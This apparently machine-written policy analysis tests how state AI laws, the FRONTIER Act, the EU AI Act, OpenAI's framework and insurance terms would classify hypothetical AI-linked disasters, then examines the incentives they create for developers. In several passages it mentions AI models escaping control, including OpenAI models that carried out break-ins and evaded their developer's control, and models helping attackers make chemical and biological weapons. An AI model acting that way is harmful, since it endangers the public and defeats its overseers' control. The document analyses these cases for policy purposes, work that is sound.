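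Reinsurers could easily recognise this as a single event, because one update went out to every computer in little over an hour. Whether they had to pay would depend on how the losses were spread. An insurer with 15% of a $1.08 billion insured loss would owe $162 million, of which its reinsurer would pay $62 million. If the insured loss were $540 million, the same share would be $81 million, and the insurer would recover nothing from its reinsurer.

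The CG 40 47 exclusion would probably apply to lawsuits against the company that ran the agent. Standard liability policies count the loss of use of an undamaged computer as property damage, and the exclusion's definition of generative AI lists code as an example of output. The exclusion wouldn't affect customers' own cyber policies, which pay for their lost income.

### Five attacks with 12 deaths each

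Suppose five people who have never met use the same model over six months to make chemical weapons. Each gets expert-level help and kills 12 people, so 60 people die.

The attacks fit California's weapons pathway, and the total is above 50, but they are probably five incidents, each with far too few deaths to qualify. SB 53 requires the harm to arise from a single incident "involving a frontier model" doing one of the listed things, so an official could argue that the incident is the model's help rather than the attack that followed. That argument would be reasonable if all five attackers had shared instructions from one conversation, but it would probably fail if there were five separate conversations.

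A real chemical attack that killed 12 people could easily meet the threshold, because serious injuries count as well as deaths. In 1995, members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin on five Tokyo subway trains at about the same time, killing 14 people and severely injuring about 50. Most people would call that one incident, and its casualties exceeded the threshold of 51. If each of the five imagined attacks killed 12 people and seriously injured 39, each would meet the threshold by itself.

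A developer that learned its model had helped someone kill 12 people in the first attack would have good reason to think the model could help someone kill 51. The model might therefore pose a catastrophic risk from then on, and the developer would have to deal with that risk under its safety plan. But it probably wouldn't have to report the attack to the state, because the model didn't escape or deceive anyone, and the remaining category of reportable incident seems to require harm above the threshold.

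The FRONTIER Act has the same gap. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the model if a larger attack seemed imminent, but would first have to find out about the smaller ones.

SB 3444 would not protect the developer from negligence claims, because even the combined total is below 100. OpenAI's definition doesn't require a single incident, so the company could add the deaths together, but it would take 167 attacks of this size to reach 2,000. Under EU law one death is enough to require a report. If the attacks happened in Europe, a developer that had signed the code would have to file five reports, each within ten days of learning that its model was involved.

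Suppose each of the five attacks costs the same insurer $40 million. Its reinsurer would pay nothing if the attacks counted as separate events, because none reaches the $100 million attachment point, but would pay $100 million if they counted as a single $200 million event. The insurer would find it hard to prove that attacks by five strangers were one event, though the contract might allow it to group losses by a shared cause. The CG 40 47 exclusion would apply from the first victim, so the developer's liability insurer could refuse every claim.

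### A $500 billion fall in share prices

Stock market losses can reach hundreds of billions of dollars without any physical harm. On January 27, 2025, the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model. Fault would be clearer in a hypothetical case where an AI agent publishes a false report about a large bank, investors panic, and stocks lose $500 billion in value, then regain half of it within a week.

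The loss is 500 times California's dollar threshold, but California's law and the FRONTIER Act both exclude falls in the value of equity. Even without that exclusion, the loss would have to result from conduct the laws cover. Publishing a false report isn't a cyberattack, and it would be theft by false pretence only if the agent obtained money or property by lying. Under SB 3444, the developer would have to argue that falling share prices are property damage, which is a strained reading.

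OpenAI's definition is the only one that might cover this event, even though its dollar threshold is 200 times higher than California's. The definition refers to "economic damage" and doesn't exclude falls in share prices. The $250 billion that investors regained within a week could hardly count. The other $250 billion would be above the threshold if it reflected real losses, such as those from businesses that failed because they could no longer borrow. If the shares had been overpriced, it would be hard to describe the fall as damage.

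The event probably wouldn't be a serious incident in the EU, because nobody was hurt and a lower share price isn't obviously harm to property. Property and cyber insurers would receive few claims, so the reinsurance contract probably wouldn't pay. Shareholders might sue the directors of the company that ran the agent. CG 40 47 wouldn't affect those claims, but an "absolute" AI exclusion in the directors' policy could remove the directors' cover.

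### A biological release with partly public instructions

Finally, suppose someone with basic laboratory training uses a model to make a biological weapon and releases it inside a building. Sixty people suffer serious injuries, and nobody dies. Published papers contained part of the instructions, and the model supplied the rest.

This event comes closest to meeting California's definition, but a developer could dispute several points, starting with the number of injuries. If a court decided that ten victims who recovered within days weren't seriously injured, only 50 would remain, and the law requires more than 50. In 1984, followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated salad bars in Oregon with salmonella, making 751 people ill. Forty-five went to hospital and none died. If only the hospital cases count as serious injuries, that attack falls six short of the 51 required.

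The developer could also rely on the exclusion for public information. Suppose an attacker with only the published papers would have had a 5% chance of success, and the model raised that to 40%. The model would then have added most of the danger, so the exclusion shouldn't apply. If the papers alone had given the attacker a 35% chance, the developer would have a much better case. Nobody could measure these chances precisely, so each side would hire experts to estimate them.

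A third dispute would be about whether the help was "expert-level". If the three disputes were independent and the state had an 80% chance of winning each, it would have a 51% chance of winning all three. A definition with many requirements can therefore leave the result uncertain even when each requirement is probably met.

The FRONTIER Act requires the help to be "not publicly available" rather than expert-level. The part that only the model supplied should meet this requirement, unless a rival's public model offered the same help. SB 3444 doesn't cover the event, because 60 injuries are below the bill's threshold of 100. If SB 3444 and SB 315 were both law in Illinois, the release could be a catastrophic risk under SB 315 but not a critical harm under SB 3444, and the developer could still face negligence claims.

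In the EU, serious harm to one person's health meets the definition, and the first report would be due within 15 days. OpenAI's definition requires thousands of casualties, but the company's safeguards would probably still apply, because a model that gave a beginner this much help should have reached OpenAI's High threshold for biology.

At $1 million each, the 60 victims' claims would come to $60 million, so the reinsurer would owe nothing unless closing and cleaning the building added at least another $40 million. Many contracts also exclude biological attacks. CG 40 47 would let the developer's liability insurer refuse the injury claims, because it requires only that the injuries "arise out of" generative AI.

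### Which part of the definition excludes each event

"Probably" and "unclear" mark the doubtful results in the table. For reinsurance, "yes" means the reinsurer pays, whereas for CG 40 47 it means the exclusion removes cover the policy would otherwise provide.

| | 2026 break-ins | CrowdStrike-style outage | Five attacks, 60 deaths | $500 billion share fall | Biological release, 60 injured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
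| State laws, catastrophic risk | No | No | Probably no | No | Probably yes |
| State laws, reportable incident | Probably no | No | Probably no | No | Probably yes |
| FRONTIER Act, catastrophic risk | No | No | Probably no | No | Probably yes |
| FRONTIER Act, reportable incident | Probably yes | Probably no | Probably no | No | Probably yes |
| SB 3444, critical harm | No | Probably no | No | Probably no | No |
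| EU AI Act, serious incident | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Probably no | Yes |
| OpenAI, severe harm | No | No | No | Unclear | No |
| Per-event reinsurance | No | Unclear | Probably no | Probably no | Probably no |
| Generative AI exclusion, CG 40 47 | Probably no | Probably yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Changing one part of the definition at a time can show why the state laws omit each event. Lowering the casualty figure from 50 to 10 would bring in all five attacks and settle the argument about ten patients in the biological release. The laws would still omit the outage and the fall in share prices.

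Removing the single-incident rule would also bring in the five attacks, but none of the other excluded events. The 12 deaths in each attack fall below the threshold, but the combined 60 would meet it if they could be counted together.

The outage did billions of dollars of damage but doesn't meet California's definition because it fits none of the three pathways. Legislators could add a pathway for serious errors by unsupervised agents, but they might also have to count repair costs or lost business as property damage. The break-ins fit two of the pathways, since OpenAI's models carried out a cyberattack and evaded their developer's control, but they did too little damage to meet the definition.

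Removing the exclusion for share prices would not bring in the $500 billion fall, since that event probably has no pathway either. Leaving out the fall is easy to defend, because a safety plan can do little about investor sentiment. The exclusion for public information doesn't clearly rule out any of the five events, but it makes the biological release harder to classify.

SB 3444 and OpenAI's definition exclude the two attacks on people only because the attacks fall below their numerical thresholds. The reinsurance results depend on insured losses and how the contract groups them, so a different attachment point could change several results. CG 40 47 has no numerical threshold and applies most clearly to the two events with deaths or injuries.

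The state reporting rules exclude the break-ins for a different reason than the definition of catastrophic risk does. Their loss-of-control category requires a death or an injury, so changing the 50-person or $1 billion figure would not make an escape reportable. Arnold and Llerena argue that companies should report loss of control even when it does no harm, along with other events that reveal unexpected abilities or failed safeguards. They point out that officials often need the information a report is meant to provide before they can tell whether an incident involved deception or a higher risk. Even when an incident is reportable, officials would learn little at first, because Gluck's summary of what a report must contain lists only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model.

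OpenAI asked for a stronger law a month after its disclosure (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The Governor of California also recommended expanding incident reporting in November. If legislators only removed the injury requirement, officials would hear about the next escape but still might not hear about an attack that killed 12 people with a model's help. To cover such an attack, the law would also need a reporting category for weapons assistance that leads to any death.

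## What behaviour do the definitions reward?

Companies can read these definitions before anything goes wrong, so the wording may affect how they behave as well as how officials classify a disaster. A developer might try to stay below a threshold, avoid tests that could reveal problems, publish promises that are hard to break, or take risks that could cause more damage than it could ever pay for. It could do most of this legally.

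### Staying below a threshold

Nobody has measured how AI developers respond to harm thresholds. California's law has been in force for less than a year, and Khan counts only about five frontier developers. The best evidence comes from French employers and American banks, whose legal duties depend on their size.

For many years, a French firm that reached 50 employees had to set up a works council and a safety committee, share profits with its staff and take on several other duties. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, studied tax records from 1995 to 2007 and found far fewer firms with 50 employees than with 49. They estimated that the duties cost larger firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour, and that the economy lost 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely.

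Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, instead counted employees using social security records, which employers can't easily manipulate. The peak at 49 disappeared. Many firms had apparently kept growing but reported fewer employees on their tax returns, and there was no substantial penalty for under-reporting. Whether a firm had a works council depended on the size it declared, not on the more accurate count. If many firms were evading the rules this way, the rules may have cost the economy less than the earlier study estimated.

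American banks seem to manage their growth to stay below regulatory thresholds. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress imposed stricter rules on banks with more than $50 billion in assets. The Cleveland Fed's *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks* (2026) found that about three-quarters of the quarterly observations of banks with between $40 billion and $60 billion in assets fell below that threshold. Once regulators removed it, the clustering eased and banks grew past $50 billion roughly twice as often. New clusters appeared below new thresholds at $100 billion and $250 billion, although several banks crossed those too.

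The costs that banks were avoiding look small. The Cleveland Fed cites an estimate that the rules cost a bank with just over $50 billion in assets about $4 million a year. Only about $1 million of that came from crossing the $50 billion line, and the rest came from rules that start at $10 billion. *Regulatory Tripwires*, a paper from ICLE, a think tank critical of many financial rules, attributes the whole $4.16 million to the $50 billion line. But it also reports that crossing $10 billion cuts profits by 0.41% and crossing $50 billion cuts them by 0.11%, which fits the $1 million figure better.

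Avoidance can also hurt the people a rule is meant to help. In *Strategically Staying Small*, Cespedes, Nickerson and Parra (2022) found that banks clustered below a $250 million threshold in lending rules from 1995. Banks near the threshold began rejecting more loan applications in the poorer areas that the rules targeted, and other banks didn't make up the difference.

The AI laws have size thresholds of this kind, at 10^26 training operations and $500 million in revenue. California's legislators blocked some obvious ways to avoid them. According to AGORA's copy of the statute, a developer must count its affiliates' revenue and the computing it uses for later fine-tuning, so it gains little by splitting up the company or the training run. The French tax returns show why it matters whether outsiders can check who is covered, and the Department of Technology must also consider this when it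 recommends changes to the thresholds.

An employer can stay below a staffing threshold by hiring only 49 people, but a developer can't plan for a disaster to stop at 50 deaths. It can only choose which outcome to describe in its forecast. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 1% chance each year that someone will use its model in a chemical attack. It expects a typical attack to kill or seriously injure 30 people, but thinks one in five would pass 50. If it describes the typical attack, the expected harm falls below California's threshold. If it describes the worst fifth of attacks, it has found a 1-in-500 yearly chance of a catastrophe. Both descriptions are accurate, and the statute doesn't specify which one to use.

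The closest parallel is therefore the French firms' tax returns, because the firms changed the number they reported more easily than they changed their business. California limits this by prohibiting materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer that published the typical case and hid its own estimate of the worst one could be breaking the law. Capability thresholds also help, because a model's score on a biology test doesn't depend on anyone's forecast of casualties. After a disaster, people would argue about the actual count instead of the forecast, and a liability shield like the one in SB 3444 could make a developer want a higher number.

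### Choosing not to look

A risk must be foreseeable to count as catastrophic, and what a developer can foresee depends partly on what it has tested. If a test reveals a danger, the developer has to deal with it under its safety plan, can't mislead the public about it, and has a record that investigators may later find. A developer that never runs the test avoids this work and legal exposure, at least for a while.

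For example, a $2 million test might have a 10% chance of revealing a danger that would cost $100 million to fix. Running the test costs the company $12 million on average, while skipping it costs nothing this year.

People avoid inconvenient information, at least in the laboratory. In a 2007 experiment by Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang, about three-quarters of participants gave up a dollar to treat a stranger fairly when they could see how their choice would affect the other person. When participants had to click a button to find out, more than four in ten didn't, even though it was free. This evidence is only suggestive for companies, which may behave differently because they have lawyers, rivals and safety staff.

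Ignorance also gives a developer limited legal protection, because courts usually ask what a reasonable developer would have anticipated, not what this one knew. The California legislature wrote in SB 53 that advanced models could pose catastrophic risks through hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. A developer would struggle to argue later that nobody could have foreseen those three, especially if its rivals were already testing for them. The defence is more plausible for a new kind of danger that no company has tested for yet.

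State laws also require some risk assessment. A large developer in California must publish summaries of its risk assessments. It must also send the state a summary of any assessments of the risks from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. But Gluck points out that neither California nor New York explicitly requires any particular test. A developer also has to disclose how far outside evaluators took part, but it can lawfully report that none did.

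Illinois goes further with yearly independent audits, which start in January 2028. The Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) also describes standards for auditors' expertise and financial conflicts of interest. Developers must publish redacted audit reports, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*.

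An audit may still miss tests that a company never planned to run. Khan raises this kind of problem with the similar audits in OpenAI's federal blueprint, in which a developer would choose and pay the auditor who checks whether it had followed its own framework. She suggests rotating auditors or having someone else select them. She adds that the government could do the assessments itself, since there are so few developers.

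Whistleblowers can reveal problems that an auditor doesn't see. In California, large developers must give safety staff an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates on any investigation. If a protected employee shows that speaking up contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Illinois also protects employees, but New York's act has no whistleblower section. A late change to California's bill removed contractors from its protections, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. That leaves a significant gap if a developer hires outside specialists to run its most sensitive tests.

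Whistleblower protection works best when an employee already knows something, such as a frightening test result or the company's failure to run a test it had promised. An employee who only suspects that a test would have gone badly, had anyone run it, has much less to disclose.

Recent conduct gives some reason to hope that developers will not choose strategic ignorance. After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic searched its own test records and published the incidents it found. But European regulators later questioned Anthropic about its findings, and a developer that had not searched its records would have had no findings to explain.

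### Making promises that are hard to break

California can fine a large developer for failing to follow the safety framework that the developer wrote. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that the bill doesn't set any particular standards for what companies disclose. Large developers therefore decide much of what the state can enforce against them.

Suppose one company promises to stop training within 24 hours if a model passes a named biology test, and another promises to "take appropriate measures". If both take three days to stop, only the first has clearly broken its framework, so the more precise promise creates the legal risk.

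OpenAI's documents fit this pattern. In its voluntary Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to halt development at the Critical level, but the framework it wrote for California has no such promise. The difference doesn't prove that fear of penalties shaped the wording, since OpenAI wrote the documents for different purposes.

The penalties are small compared with the harm the laws address. California's maximum penalty of $1 million is 0.1% of the $1 billion in damage that defines a catastrophe, and the $3 million maximum for repeat violations in New York and Illinois is 0.3%. A company that could save $20 million by dropping a promised safeguard would still save money even if the state caught it and imposed the maximum fine several times.

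California's statute doesn't specify how to count violations. If a company leaves out a safeguard for 30 days, that could be one violation, with a penalty of up to $1 million, or 30 violations, with penalties of up to $30 million. The FRONTIER Act counts each day as a separate violation. New York's attorney general can also ask for an injunction, according to Gluck, so a court there could order a developer to keep its promise.

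One advantage of small penalties is that they give companies less reason to write vaguely. If legislators raised the maximum to $100 million and changed nothing else, a careful general counsel would delete every number and deadline from the company's framework. Larger penalties for broken promises work better alongside minimum standards for what a company must promise. Governor Newsom's office recommended such standards in November 2026.

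California requires a developer's framework to cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, the security of model weights and the dangers of internal use. The developer must describe how it "approaches" each one. New York uses the word "handles" instead, which Gluck thinks may signal a slightly greater expectation of practical detail. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version within 30 days and justify the change, so rivals, journalists and customers can see when it drops a promise.

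A comment on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the ban on misleading statements gives companies a reason to avoid talking publicly about catastrophic risk at all. California exempts statements that are reasonable and made in good faith, and developers can't stay silent in the documents they must publish. But interviews and blog posts are voluntary, and a cautious legal department may well prefer fewer of them.

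### Taking risks a company can't pay for

The incentives so far come mostly from rules that apply before a disaster. Liability is supposed to make a company careful by charging it afterwards for the harm it causes, but that works only if the company can pay.

Suppose an accident has probability *p* and would cause harm *L*, and the company can lose at most its assets, *A*. If it is certain to be held liable, it expects to pay:

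*p* × min(*L*, *A*)

The term min(*L*, *A*) is the smaller of *L* and *A*. If the company has $10 billion and faces a 1% chance of causing $5 billion of harm, it expects to pay $50 million, which is also the expected harm to everyone else, so its incentive to prevent the harm is about right. If the harm would be $100 billion, the expected harm rises to $1 billion, but the company expects to pay only $100 million, because it can't lose more than it has.

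Suppose a $200 million safeguard would halve the chance of the $100 billion disaster. It would prevent $500 million of expected harm, so it is worth buying. But it would save the company only $50 million. The table, which leaves out insurers' overheads and profits, shows how different arrangements change that result.

| Arrangement | Victims receive | Company's expected cost without the safeguard | What the safeguard saves the company | Worth buying for the company? |
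|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enough assets to pay in full | $100 billion | $1 billion | $500 million | Yes |
| $10 billion in assets, no insurance | $10 billion | $100 million | $50 million | No |
| The same assets, plus a $1 billion policy at a fixed premium | $11 billion | $100 million, plus the premium | $50 million | No |
| The same policy, but an AI exclusion applies | $10 billion | $100 million, plus the premium | $50 million | No |
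| Compulsory insurance for the full loss, priced by risk | $100 billion | $1 billion in premiums | $500 million | Yes |
| Free government backstop above the first $500 million | $100 billion | $5 million | $2.5 million | No |

The free backstop compensates victims fully but leaves the company with almost no reason to be careful. Compulsory insurance compensates victims and gives the company a reason to be careful, provided the insurer can tell a safe developer from a dangerous one. However, no insurer offers close to $100 billion of AI cover.

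Exclusions have more effect when losses are smaller. If the harm were $1 billion and the policy covered all of it at a fixed premium, the company would lose nothing, so the safeguard would save it nothing. With an exclusion, the company would have to pay the $1 billion itself, which restores its reason to take care. If a business with $5 million in assets causes $50 million of harm, the same exclusion mainly hurts the victims. They would receive $5 million instead of the $50 million that a policy with a high enough limit would pay.

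Economists call a defendant who can't pay "judgment-proof". Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that such defendants take too little care, engage too much in risky activities and have less reason to buy insurance. In 1984, he argued that inability to pay is one reason to regulate safety in advance instead of relying on lawsuits.

Companies may also limit the assets they could lose to liability claims. In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990), Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins estimated that efforts to avoid liability had increased the number of small corporations in the United States by roughly 20% between 1967 and 1980. An AI company could similarly put its riskiest work in a subsidiary with few assets, although courts sometimes make a parent company pay.

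Gabriel Weil applied the problem to AI in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He proposed compulsory insurance and punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. In the example above, the company could not pay for $90 billion of the possible harm. If one such disaster is expected for every 100 minor accidents of the same kind, a court could add $900 million to the damages for each minor accident. The company would then pay for the whole risk while it was still solvent. However, a court would have to estimate the 100-to-one ratio without ever having seen the disaster. Courts also usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, so the proposal would need a change in the law.

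The limited-assets problem is less serious for the richest developers. Google's parent company is worth trillions of dollars, so its shareholders would bear most of a $100 billion loss. The problem is more serious for start-ups, and for harms that would cost more than any company is worth, such as a pandemic. The state laws exempt frontier developers below a $500 million revenue threshold from the duty to publish and follow a safety framework, even though liability is least likely to restrain these smaller companies.

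### Should the thresholds be high, low or layered?

The usual argument for a high, fixed threshold is that everyone knows where it is. ICLE accepts that such thresholds give companies certainty and let regulators concentrate on what matters most, though it thinks legislators often set them badly. OpenAI makes a similar case in its federal blueprint, which would narrowly target the most capable systems and avoid burdening start-ups. Khan calls this focus on the worst risks defensible, because that is where a catastrophe would come from, but also convenient, because it moves much of the burden from developers to the government.

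High thresholds also prevent large numbers of trivial reports. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, a threshold that Congress set in 1970 and that would now be more than $80,000 if it had risen with prices. ICLE argues that the many resulting low-value reports may hide the suspicious ones.

A fixed number also gives an official less room to punish a company for political reasons, though it helps less if the same test depends on a disputed word such as "imminent". Politics can still influence which number legislators choose. ICLE describes the $10 billion threshold in a 2010 law on debit-card fees as a compromise to win votes. Legislators held no dedicated hearing on it and included no adjustment for inflation.

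The argument for low thresholds is that they give early warning. Arnold and Llerena want companies to report losses of control that hurt nobody, because a later one might hurt someone. Mowshowitz thinks the existing thresholds have always been too high. A low threshold creates little work when the only consequence is a report. If developers filed 1,000 reports a year and each took an official ten hours to review, about six full-time staff could handle them. There are so few developers that they are unlikely to file as many reports as banks file about cash, unless the law requires one for every brief escape from a test environment.

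The same low threshold would be much harder to defend if it triggered a shutdown, because a mistaken suspension can cut thousands of businesses off from a model they depend on, while a mistaken report wastes a few hours. It therefore makes sense to set a lower threshold for reporting than for blocking. The FRONTIER Act, sponsored by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, requires a report of any loss of control but reserves suspension for an imminent catastrophic risk. Newsom's recommendations also combine wider reporting with an emergency power to order a shutdown.

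Evidence from banking modestly supports layered thresholds. After regulators replaced the single $50 billion threshold with several, banks clustered less at $250 billion than at $100 billion. The Cleveland Fed suggests this is because crossing $250 billion mostly tightens rules a bank already follows, while crossing $100 billion adds new ones. Companies seem to have less reason to stay below a threshold when crossing it adds less regulation, although the number of banks is too small for much confidence.

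Under OpenAI's blueprint, companies would report dangerous model behaviour and unauthorised access to sensitive weights, but the federal evaluator could only recommend changes, not block a release. If the evaluator missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan objects that the system would be weakest when the evaluator was busiest. A developer would also have little reason to help a slow evaluation finish on time.

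Layers can discourage honesty if a report at the bottom leads too easily to an order at the top. A developer that expects every admission to become evidence for a suspension has a reason to investigate less and report narrowly. American aviation regulators faced a similar problem with pilots, and generally waive the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA. The waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents, and regulators can still ground an unsafe aircraft. An AI law could waive the fine for a developer that reports promptly and honestly, while still letting officials act on the reported danger.
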